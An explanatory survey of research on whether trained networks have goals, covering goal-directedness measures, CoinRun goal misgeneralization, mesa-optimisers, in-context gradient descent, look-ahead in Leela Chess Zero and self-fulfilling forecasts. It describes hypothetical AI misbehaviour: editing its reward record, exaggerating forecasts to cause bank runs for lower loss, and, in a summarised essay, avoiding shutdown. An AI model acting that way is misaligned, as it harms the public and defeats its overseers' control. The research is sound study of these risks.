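Whether a trained model has a goal depends on whether the test includes training. If the developers had used different text or a different loss, gradient descent would have produced different weights, so the training process adapts. The finished model's weights are frozen, so it doesn't adapt in this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning process is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally is not. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process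 that created them.

Butlin disagrees, and counts a frozen policy as an agent because its actions still result from the right kind of learning. Abel and colleagues argue that the field has been too quick to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop, and too slow to study agents that keep adapting. Whether to call a frozen policy an agent is partly a choice about words, but it matters for predicting how a model will behave in use. A policy that can't adapt will keep doing what used to work, as the CoinRun agent did when the experimenters moved the coin.

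The word "generally" also allows for exceptions. The recurrent network with two levers passes the test because it changes its choice after a few failures, with its weights frozen. A language model also passes if it plays a game differently when told in the prompt that the lowest score now wins.

Neither case shows a desire for low training loss. To test for one, experimenters would have to change how the model's predictions relate to its loss. They might convince a model that a bug in the training program now gives the lowest loss to the least likely words. A model that wanted low loss would then start predicting unlikely words, while one that had only learned to predict text would carry on as before. The two would behave the same on the training data, so on the causal account achieving low loss is not enough for a model to have low loss as a goal.

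### Measuring goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or no answer, which can depend on how the researcher draws the causal diagram. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It bases a measure on Dennett's idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which expresses how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given utility function.

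The calculation compares the system with a family of imaginary agents that pursue the utility U with varying reliability. For a single choice between n actions, the imaginary agent with reliability β chooses action d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected U, given d and s)

At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more consistently. For each level of success, this is the most random behaviour that achieves it, so the prediction assumes nothing about the agent except that it pursues U. If π is the behaviour of the real system, its goal-directedness towards U is

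MEG = max over β of the average, under π, of [ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

In words, the researcher finds the imaginary agent that best predicts the real system, and subtracts the score of a uniform guess.

Suppose a system chooses between two actions, with utilities 1 and 0, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The best-matching agent has β = ln 9, about 2.2, because it also picks the better action 90% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Uniform guessing gives −ln 2, or −0.693. The goal-directedness is the difference, 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

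| How often the system chooses the better action | Goal-directedness (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A system that chooses the better action only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. A system that fails this consistently is no more likely to be doing so by accident than one that succeeds as consistently.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues placed an agent in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they doubled the size of the goal from one square to two, the score of a perfect policy fell from 37.8 to 21.4. More policies do well when the goal is easier, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it.

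If the bottle cap's two "actions" are staying on and coming off, and the utility is the amount of water in the bottle, the cap always takes the better action and gets the highest possible score, 0.69. To get a sensible answer, the researcher has to include situations in which staying on is the worse action. Suppose the bottle is full half the time, and the other half it stands empty under a running tap, where coming off would let water in. The cap stays on in both cases, so it takes the better action half the time and scores 0.

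### The score of an accurate predictor

An accurate predictor can be scored in the same way, with negative loss as the utility. In the fair-coin example, suppose the predictor must give heads a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. The 50% forecast has the lowest average loss, so a predictor that always gives it scores ln 3 (about 1.10), the maximum for three possible actions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that any policy that always takes the only best action gets the maximum score.

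Low loss isn't enough to show that a model has a goal. On fair coin flips, a one-line program that always returns 50% scores as well as a language model that understands coins. If the coin is sometimes biased and the text describes the bias, the language model scores better than the program, which shows that it responds to the text. But this doesn't show that the model is trying to minimise its loss, because the best forecast always gives the lowest loss, and a model that aimed only to forecast well would behave the same way.

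Counting the loss as an outcome also creates a problem. The loss on a fixed text depends on the text, which the model cannot change, and on the model's forecasts, which are its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that almost any system looks fully goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. If the researcher counts only things outside the model's own outputs, the model has nothing left to influence. Another of their theorems then gives a score of exactly zero, since a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. The same accurate predictor can therefore get the highest possible score or zero, depending on whether its forecasts count as part of the outcome.

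A further theorem is more informative about reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent's actions affect Y only through X. Then the agent's goal-directedness score towards X, allowing for any utility function over X, is at least as high as its score towards Y. If a coding agent's reward depends only on whether the tests pass, its behaviour will look at least as directed at passing tests as at reward. By this measure, no amount of success on ordinary tasks could make reward the better explanation of its behaviour. Reward could be the better explanation only if the agent had another way to affect it, such as editing the record of its reward.

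### Language models in block worlds and grids

Tom Everitt, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on both *Discovering Agents* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, later helped develop a measure for language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures confuse having a goal with being good at reaching it. They define goal-directedness as the share of its relevant abilities that a model uses towards a goal it has been given:

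GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

In one task, a model is asked to build the tallest two-block tower it can, after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument as often as it likes. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, so a random tower averages 15 cm. Suppose a separate test of the model's measuring skill implies that it could average 17 cm, but it averages 16.5. Its goal-directedness is the improvement it made over a random tower divided by the improvement it could have made, which is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

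The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. A model often took many measurements when its only task was to find the height of a block, but fewer when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. All eight models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

The definition is still useful for thinking about loss. A weak model can be fully goal-directed if it uses all its ability to pursue the goal, and a more capable model can perform better while using less of its ability. For example, a small language model with a loss of 3.5 might use all its ability to predict text, while a larger one with a loss of 2.5 might not. Comparing their losses shows which one predicts better, but not how much of its ability each one uses.

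*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the causal test on a frozen model. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk through mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route were towards the key.

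The drop from 100% to 17% suggests that the model fetched the key mostly because it was useful. The remaining 17% looks more like a habit of collecting keys, although a model unsure of the rules might also take one just in case. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model took the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in an identical maze without the key. Rotating or reflecting the mazes made no significant difference, so the model's difficulty with keys was not due to a general problem with layout.

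Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't show what a model's goals are. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or behave well because doing so serves some other goal. So they also trained probes, small programs that read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the map, even when the map was wrong.

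The goal that the probes found was a square in a maze, which the prompt had told the model to reach. The experiment is evidence that a language model can represent a goal given in its prompt and act on it, but the researchers did not look for any representation of the loss the model was trained on.

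## What can lie behind the same low loss

Arghal and colleagues looked inside their language model because its moves through the maze could have come from several processes. A low loss is even more ambiguous, since it sums up a network's behaviour on a whole dataset in one number. Researchers have found networks with equally good scores that work quite differently inside, and some that perform their own optimisation while they run.

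### Learning a pattern or memorising the answers

The classic demonstration comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, and replaced every training label with one picked at random. One frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". The pictures then contained no information about the labels, so a network could get the training labels right only by memorising them.

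The team trained several image classifiers, standard at the time, on both versions of the data with the same settings.

| Network | Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | True | 100% | 50.51% |
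| One hidden layer | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With ten categories, guessing gets about 10% right, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful about new images. But their training scores were nearly the same as those of the networks trained on true labels, and training them took only slightly longer. A larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about a million training images in 1,000 categories. The networks could even memorise labels for images of pure noise.

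This is possible because the networks are so large. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, that is a little over 100,000 weights, and the small Inception network had 1.6 million.

One network can also learn a pattern and memorise examples at the same time. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly, but their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. They seem to have learned the pattern that remained and memorised the exceptions.

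Later work found that networks trained on random labels can do more than memorise. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained networks on random labels and then trained them further on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, because the networks had picked up properties of the images. It could also hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised. It is still unclear why networks that can memorise everything usually learn the pattern instead, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from that question.

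If we inferred goals from training loss alone, we would have to attribute the same goal to both Inception networks, although only one can recognise a frog. Testing them on new images easily separates these two, but such a test helps less when two networks both get the new examples right.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Researchers like to train small networks on it because they can work out in detail how the networks compute the answer.

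A single network can change its method during training. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who divided training on this task into three phases: the network memorises its examples, then forms a general method for adding, and finally removes what it memorised. Its training loss is already low by the end of the first phase, so the network can have the same low loss when it relies on memorised examples as when it later uses a general method.

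Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the general method can differ too. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found two main methods among networks that got every answer right.

Both methods place the numbers round a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, each step is 30°, so 2 is at 60° and 4 is at 120°. The method called the Clock adds these angles to get 180°, the position of 6. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, so to add two angles it has to multiply their sines and cosines together, as in cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

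The Pizza method avoids the multiplication by taking the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 2 and 4 is in the direction of 3, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 5. On a clock, 7 and 11 also add up to 6, and their midpoint is in the opposite direction, towards 9. All the pairs that add up to 6 therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

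This fails for 0 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. The midpoint's distance from the centre is the cosine of half the angle between the two numbers, which is 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and 0 for 0 and 6. A Pizza network's confidence in its answer should therefore be lower when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, whereas a Clock network's confidence should not depend on how far apart they are.

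Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the methods apart. In a network whose attention they fixed at a constant value, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network covered the gaps by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8% of answers right with only one circle and 91.4% with three. Networks with ordinary attention looked more like the Clock, and the method changed quite sharply as the researchers increased the attention. Many networks fitted neither description, as only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

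Two papers from 2025 dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and examined whole groups of neurons together. Both networks arranged the pairs of numbers in the same disc, which is the Pizza pattern. After training hundreds more networks, the team concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their representations, produced a doughnut shape, but flattening the doughnut gives the disc.

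In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks use a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and together the groups pick out one. McCracken and colleagues compare the different networks to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

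If they are right, the 2023 result is a weaker example than it first seemed, because a perfect score largely determined the general method, though not the details of the calculation. That may be special to modular addition, where every question has exactly one right answer and the training examples cover most of the possible questions. Researchers also had to examine the inside of the networks to find the shared method, and they still disagree about how to describe it. None of their descriptions includes a measure of how well the network is doing. The networks work with angles and candidate answers, and the loss appears only in the program that trained them.

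### The coin and the end of the level

Using a different method of addition does not give a network a different goal. To find networks that get the same score but pursue different goals, researchers have to study systems that take actions.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed the CoinRun experiment for this purpose. The game generates a new level each time, with obstacles and enemies in different places. The agent starts on the left and sees only the pixels on the screen. It gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ends the level, and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin from its usual place by the right-hand wall to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It was still good at jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies.

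An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would get it. Their agent did slightly better than this baseline. A later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), reports 59.13% for the trained agent and 55.50% for the baseline, and suggests that the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. The raw success rate alone would have been misleading, because an agent that gets the coin in most levels seems to want coins.

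The agent that ran to the end could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out which. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept moving right.

The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference. So the critic learned to track the wall while the policy learned to move right, although both learned from the same rewards.

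The same team found similar results in other games. In one, the agent got a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the team made keys plentiful, the agent made detours to collect keys it could never use. In another game, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

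More varied training fixes the CoinRun problem surprisingly easily. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. If an agent that only runs right gets half the moved coins by accident, moving the coin in 2% of levels reduces its reward by 1% of the total available. That seems to be enough for training to favour an agent that looks for the coin.

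If the coin moved in only one level in 10,000, the loss would be 0.005%, and running right would earn almost the highest possible average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) suggests training on regret instead, the gap between the reward the agent got and the most it could have got. An agent that misses a moved coin has large regret on that level, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that an idealised version of this training prevents the problem. Real versions made the problem less common but did not always remove it.

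Moving right was only one of the goals that would have earned a perfect score in the original levels. The agent apparently pursued neither the coin nor the reward, which is good evidence that an agent can earn a high score without coming to want the score. This is weaker evidence about language models, which have already learned about reward from their training text.

Langosco and colleagues also point out that their experiment does not show whether the agent was optimising anything internally. A reflex to go right, and to jump if something is in the way, would explain most of what it did.

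### Networks that optimise while they run

Hubinger and colleagues describe this further possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish a system that somebody has optimised for a purpose from one that does some optimising itself. The image classifiers above are the first kind, because a trained classifier applies a fixed series of calculations to a picture without searching for anything.

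A learned optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser, belongs to the second group because it runs its own optimisation algorithm. It might compare several routes through a maze and take the shortest. The training procedure that produced it is the base optimiser, and each has its own criterion. Gradient descent might be minimising the average prediction error over a million mazes, while the network is minimising the number of steps to the exit of one maze. Minimising steps helps reduce the average error because short routes happen to give low error on those mazes, but nothing guarantees that they will on others.

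The 2019 paper raised this possibility and the question of when it would happen. Researchers have since found networks that fit the description, at least in small experiments.

### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

In the clearest case, the network's internal algorithm is gradient descent itself. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, a transformer's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

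Transformers use attention to move information between positions. For each position, an attention layer computes a query and multiplies it by a key from each of the other positions. The results determine how much of each other position's value the layer adds to the position the query came from. Standard transformers also rescale these amounts so that they add up to one. Most of the experiments here use "linear" attention, which omits that step.

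Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, followed by a new input x. One way to predict the new output is to fit the one-weight model y = wx to the examples by gradient descent, with the loss

L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η changes w to (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new input is then

wx = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

The right-hand side is also the formula for a linear attention layer. The new input x is the query, each xᵢ is a key and each yᵢ is a value. The layer multiplies the query by each key, weights the corresponding value by the result, and adds up the weighted values. This gives the same prediction as a model after one step of gradient descent, although the layer never computes w.

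For example, suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow the rule y = 3x, and the new input is 4. With η = 0.2, the layer computes 0.1 × [3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)] = 6. The right answer is 12, so one step gets halfway. The layer can also subtract its new prediction for each example from that example's y-value, which turns 3 and 6 into the remaining errors, 1.5 and 3. The next layer can use these errors to take another step.

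| | Implied w | Remaining errors on the two examples | Loss on the examples | Prediction for x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0 | 3 and 6 | 11.25 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1.5 | 1.5 and 3 | 2.81 | 6 |
| After two layers | 2.25 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 0.70 | 9 |
| After three layers | 2.625 | 0.375 and 0.75 | 0.18 | 10.5 |

This proves that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. So von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of tasks, each with a new random linear rule and, in most experiments, ten examples. They scored it only on its prediction for the final input. The trained layer did exactly as well as one step of gradient descent with the best step size and made almost identical predictions. It also went wrong in the same way on inputs larger than any in training. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the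 ones the researchers had worked out by hand.

Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent, but a slightly improved version of gradient descent matched them closely. Results with standard attention were similar, though the match was less exact.

While it runs, a network like this minimises the loss in the table, which measures how well w fits the two examples in the prompt, and it even represents its remaining errors. The training loss measures how far the network's prediction for the new input is from the right answer, averaged over many tasks. For this task, the squared error after one layer is (6 − 12)², or 36, which the network cannot calculate because the answer, 12, is not in the prompt.

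The two losses can even move in opposite directions. Suppose someone corrupts the second example to (2, −6), while the right answer for x = 4 is still 12. The first layer now predicts 0.1 × [12 − 48] = −3.6. The loss on the examples falls from 11.25 to 8.21, as gradient descent is supposed to ensure, but the squared error on the new input rises from 144 to about 243. The network still fits the examples it is given, even though this raises the error that training was meant to lower.

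So finding an optimiser inside a network does not show that the network is trying to lower its training loss. The optimiser minimises a quantity that concerns the problem in the prompt, and doing so lowered the training loss only because the examples and the answer followed the same rule in training. A network could in principle minimise an estimate of its own training loss, and these experiments do not rule that out, but showing it would take separate evidence.

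It would also be a stretch to say that this network wants to fit the examples, because it takes a fixed number of steps, one per layer, and then stops even if the fit is poor.

### Do ordinary language models do this?

Developers train ordinary language models on text from the internet, not on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that this difference matters. Showing that some transformer can carry out gradient descent is much weaker than showing that a model trained on natural text does so.

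Some of their objections concern the weights that von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, more than 99.99% of the numbers in the matrices that produce keys and queries would have to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer values near zero. The formula for the weights also divides by the number of examples in the prompt, so the weights would have to change whenever that number changed. It is unclear how this could happen in a model with fixed weights.

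Another objection is that the order of examples in a prompt can change a model's outputs, while gradient descent on a batch averages over all the examples and gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, its outputs varied considerably. They varied much less when the team trained the model on the examples instead, even with versions of gradient descent that process examples one after another.

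The team also compared the two kinds of learning by putting a few examples in the prompt and separately training the model on the same examples. The two methods favoured different words, and the prompt usually gave better results. When trained on eight examples from the news task, the model got 42% right, and it needed several hundred to reach 69%. Shen and colleagues think the model may use the prompt mainly to identify the task, and then rely on what it has already learned.

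These results make it unlikely that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B is equivalent to gradient descent on the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the original proposal, in which the model fits a small internal model to the examples. Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network that might serve as this internal model, so they tested two likely ones. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to cover only part of what happens in large language models.

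### Planning in puzzles and chess

Planning is another kind of internal optimisation, and researchers have found signs of it in networks trained to play games. In Sokoban, a player moves boxes onto marked squares by pushing them. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong move can make a puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied agents trained on Sokoban by a model-free method. The researchers could read a plan from the agents' internal activity. When they made an agent wait five steps before moving, its plan became more accurate during the wait, and it solved more puzzles with extra time.

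*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces how one of these networks builds its plan and reports similar results in four others. This supports Branwen's argument that a simple training rule can produce a planner. The plans that the researchers found consist of routes and pushes on the board.

Unlike the Sokoban networks, which are small research models, Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine. It normally combines a neural network, which receives a position and returns a probability for each legal move, with a separate search program that explores possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the search program and tests whether the network alone relies on rules of thumb or looks ahead internally.

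"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should already be processing information about h4 while choosing the knight move.

To test this, they made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that altered which move was best. They then copied the network's internal activity for a single square from the altered position into its processing of the original one. Doing this for the square of the player's move after next (h4 in the example) had an effect large enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The effect for even the most sensitive unrelated square was much smaller, equivalent to a fall from 50% to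 about 37%.

They also found a component that passes information from the later move's square to the first move's square. When they set one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, the network gave the right move a substantially lower probability in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A small probe could read the player's following move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

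This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which is what makes look-ahead a search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot with the position. Neither paper identifies a score that the network uses to choose between lines, so it is still uncertain whether Leela counts as a learned optimiser in the full sense.

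Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have chosen if its calculation had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles that Leela got wrong, stopping at an earlier layer would have given the right move. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles", and nearly half of them end in checkmate.

The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions. Probes could still read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, and interfering with the look-ahead still affected the output. But the winning move was usually a sacrifice, and the late layers tend to shift the output towards safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also failed some puzzles that it had previously solved, but it solved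 more overall.

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether a preference for safety would have lowered the training loss. Leela's network learns to match the search program, and its loss is low when it gives high probability to the moves that the program explores most. When they ran the search program on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its exploration went to the right move. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the network's next-to-last layer was closer to the training target than its final output, so the network would have had a lower loss if it had stopped one layer earlier.

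In the forgotten positions, Leela's look-ahead found the winning move, but the final layers replaced it with one that was worse for the game and usually worse for the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Leela's network uses everything it has worked out to get the lowest loss it can. A simpler explanation is that the network learned a habit of preferring safe moves. Such moves are usually right in the games Leela trained on, and the final layer does help on puzzles that Leela solves. The forgotten positions probably never came up in training, so gradient descent couldn't correct the habit there. A network that did aim for a low loss could make the same mistake if it misjudged what the search program would prefer, so the result doesn't rule out such an aim.

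## Whether language models steer towards text that is easy to predict

A model that wanted a low total loss would prefer text that is easy to predict, while one that only wanted to predict well would have no such preference. For models trained on prediction alone, steering towards easy text is therefore the clearest sign of a desire for low loss. A model could steer this way by writing monotonous text, or by making forecasts that change what people do.

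### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Suppose drivers read a model's forecast of the chance that their town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. If the forecast is below 30%, they buy petrol as usual and the real chance is 10%. If it is 30% or more, many of them fill their tanks, which raises the real chance to 50%. The model's loss is the standard −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened.

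| Forecast | Real chance of a shortage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.362 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.714 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |

Forecasts of 10% and 50% are both self-fulfilling, meaning that each is correct once the model publishes it. The expected loss is −(0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9) = 0.325 at 10%, and 0.693 at 50%. A model that wanted a low loss would publish the 10% forecast, while a model that only wanted to be correct would have no reason to prefer either.

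Here the low-loss forecast also happens to suit the drivers. But if a high forecast made a shortage 99% likely, a 99% forecast would have an expected loss of only 0.056, and a model that chose its forecasts to get a low loss would cause the shortage.

Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this, because its forecasts would be correct. The philosophers King and Mertens point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that people tend to trust a predictor with a good record even when they can't explain its success.

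Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rules assumes the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that without this assumption, the rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that the forecast with the best expected score is then usually not self-fulfilling.

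Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a probability p, the real probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling. The expected log loss is 0.325 at both 10% and 90%. The AI can do better than either by announcing about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely and lowers the expected loss to 0.252. An AI that wanted a low loss would exaggerate the danger and usually bring it about.

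The slope of the expected loss shows why exaggerating pays:

slope = (p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) × ln((1 − p)/p)

The first part is zero when the forecast is correct. The second part is the effect of changing the outcome. It multiplies f′(p), which is how fast the real probability rises with the forecast, by the logarithm, which is the loss if a run happens minus the loss if it doesn't. At 90%, the first part is zero and the second is 0.64 × (−2.2), or about −1.4, so a higher forecast still lowers the loss.

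For forecasts with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the exaggeration as small as one likes, provided the forecast has limited influence. They proved that no proper scoring rule can do this for three outcomes, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

### Why fixed text gives no push

When a language model trains on existing text written by people, f′(p) is zero, because the recorded next word is the same whatever the model predicts. Only the first part of the slope remains, and it moves the model towards the frequencies in the record. Suppose the petrol model learns from an archive in which half the weekends ended in a shortage. As with the fair coin, a forecast of 50% then has the lowest average loss, so gradient descent moves the model away from 10%, which would have lowered the loss when drivers were reading the forecasts.

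The same applies to the model's own wording. Suppose writers repeat their previous sentence 1% of the time. A model that gave repetition a 50% chance would write text that was easier to predict. But in training, its average loss on that choice would be 0.69, compared with 0.06 if it had predicted 1%. The text that followed would be no easier to predict, because the training program always supplies the recorded text next.

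The pseudonymous researcher janus made this argument in an influential 2022 essay that described models like GPT-3 as simulators. In the essay, janus reasoned that an agent that valued correct predictions should try to get text that is easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down. GPT-3's training gives no reason to expect any of this, since it never scores the consequences of the model's outputs. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to people, who can have goals that the laws of physics don't have.

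Some readers doubted that low loss makes a model simulate anything. For example, a model may only need to solve a hard sum to predict its answer, without imitating the person who wrote it down. This dispute matters little to the argument about steering, which requires only that the text be fixed.

Another reader objected that the training is less short-sighted than it sounds. A transformer reuses calculations from earlier positions, so gradient descent on the loss for a later word also adjusts those earlier calculations. A model may therefore lose a little accuracy on one word because some of its calculations there help predict the next. That is true, but it changes only the model's internal calculations, not the words it has to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) defines a myopic predictor consistently with this distinction, as one that makes each output the best prediction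 it can and does not choose early outputs to make later predictions easier.

The argument shows only that training on fixed text doesn't select for steering, so a model trained this way might still steer. According to janus, a model might come to care about the effects of its outputs anyway, though janus knew of no convincing argument that it would. Another writer worried that a superintelligent model could work out that self-fulfilling forecasts exist even if it never saw one in training. It might, but it would also need a reason to prefer forecasts that lead to easily predicted text, and that preference wouldn't have lowered its loss in training.

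### Retraining on data the model has influenced

The argument weakens when a model's outputs affect its later training data. Suppose developers keep retraining the petrol model on the weekends that followed its forecasts. If the forecast starts at 40%, half of those weekends end in a shortage, and gradient descent raises the forecast to 50%. If it starts at 20%, it falls to 10%. In the bank example, the forecast ends up at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above 60%.

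The model changes the outcomes, but each update treats them as fixed, so the second part of the slope is still missing. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, repeated gradient descent of this kind leads to a self-fulfilling forecast. Which self-fulfilling forecast it reaches depends on where it started, and another may have a lower loss.

Some situations have no self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose a road is congested 80% of the time when the model forecasts a chance of congestion below 50%, and 20% of the time otherwise. Retraining then raises low forecasts and lowers high ones, so the forecast hovers around 50% and never matches the actual rate, which is always 80% or 20%.

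Abram Demski explored these possibilities in a story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic. An intern expects the machine to choose between self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician replies that it only adjusts its outputs to look more like past observations, so it could just as easily go in circles. An engineer suspects it might maximise its errors. Demski later said the ending was partly meant to show that nobody had got it right.

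In a discussion of the story, Demski described a person who often does what the machine predicts. This makes the person's behaviour slightly more regular, and the next version of the machine learns these patterns, especially the ones that work well as suggestions. The person's behaviour then becomes even more regular and easier to predict, although no part of the machine was searching for that result.

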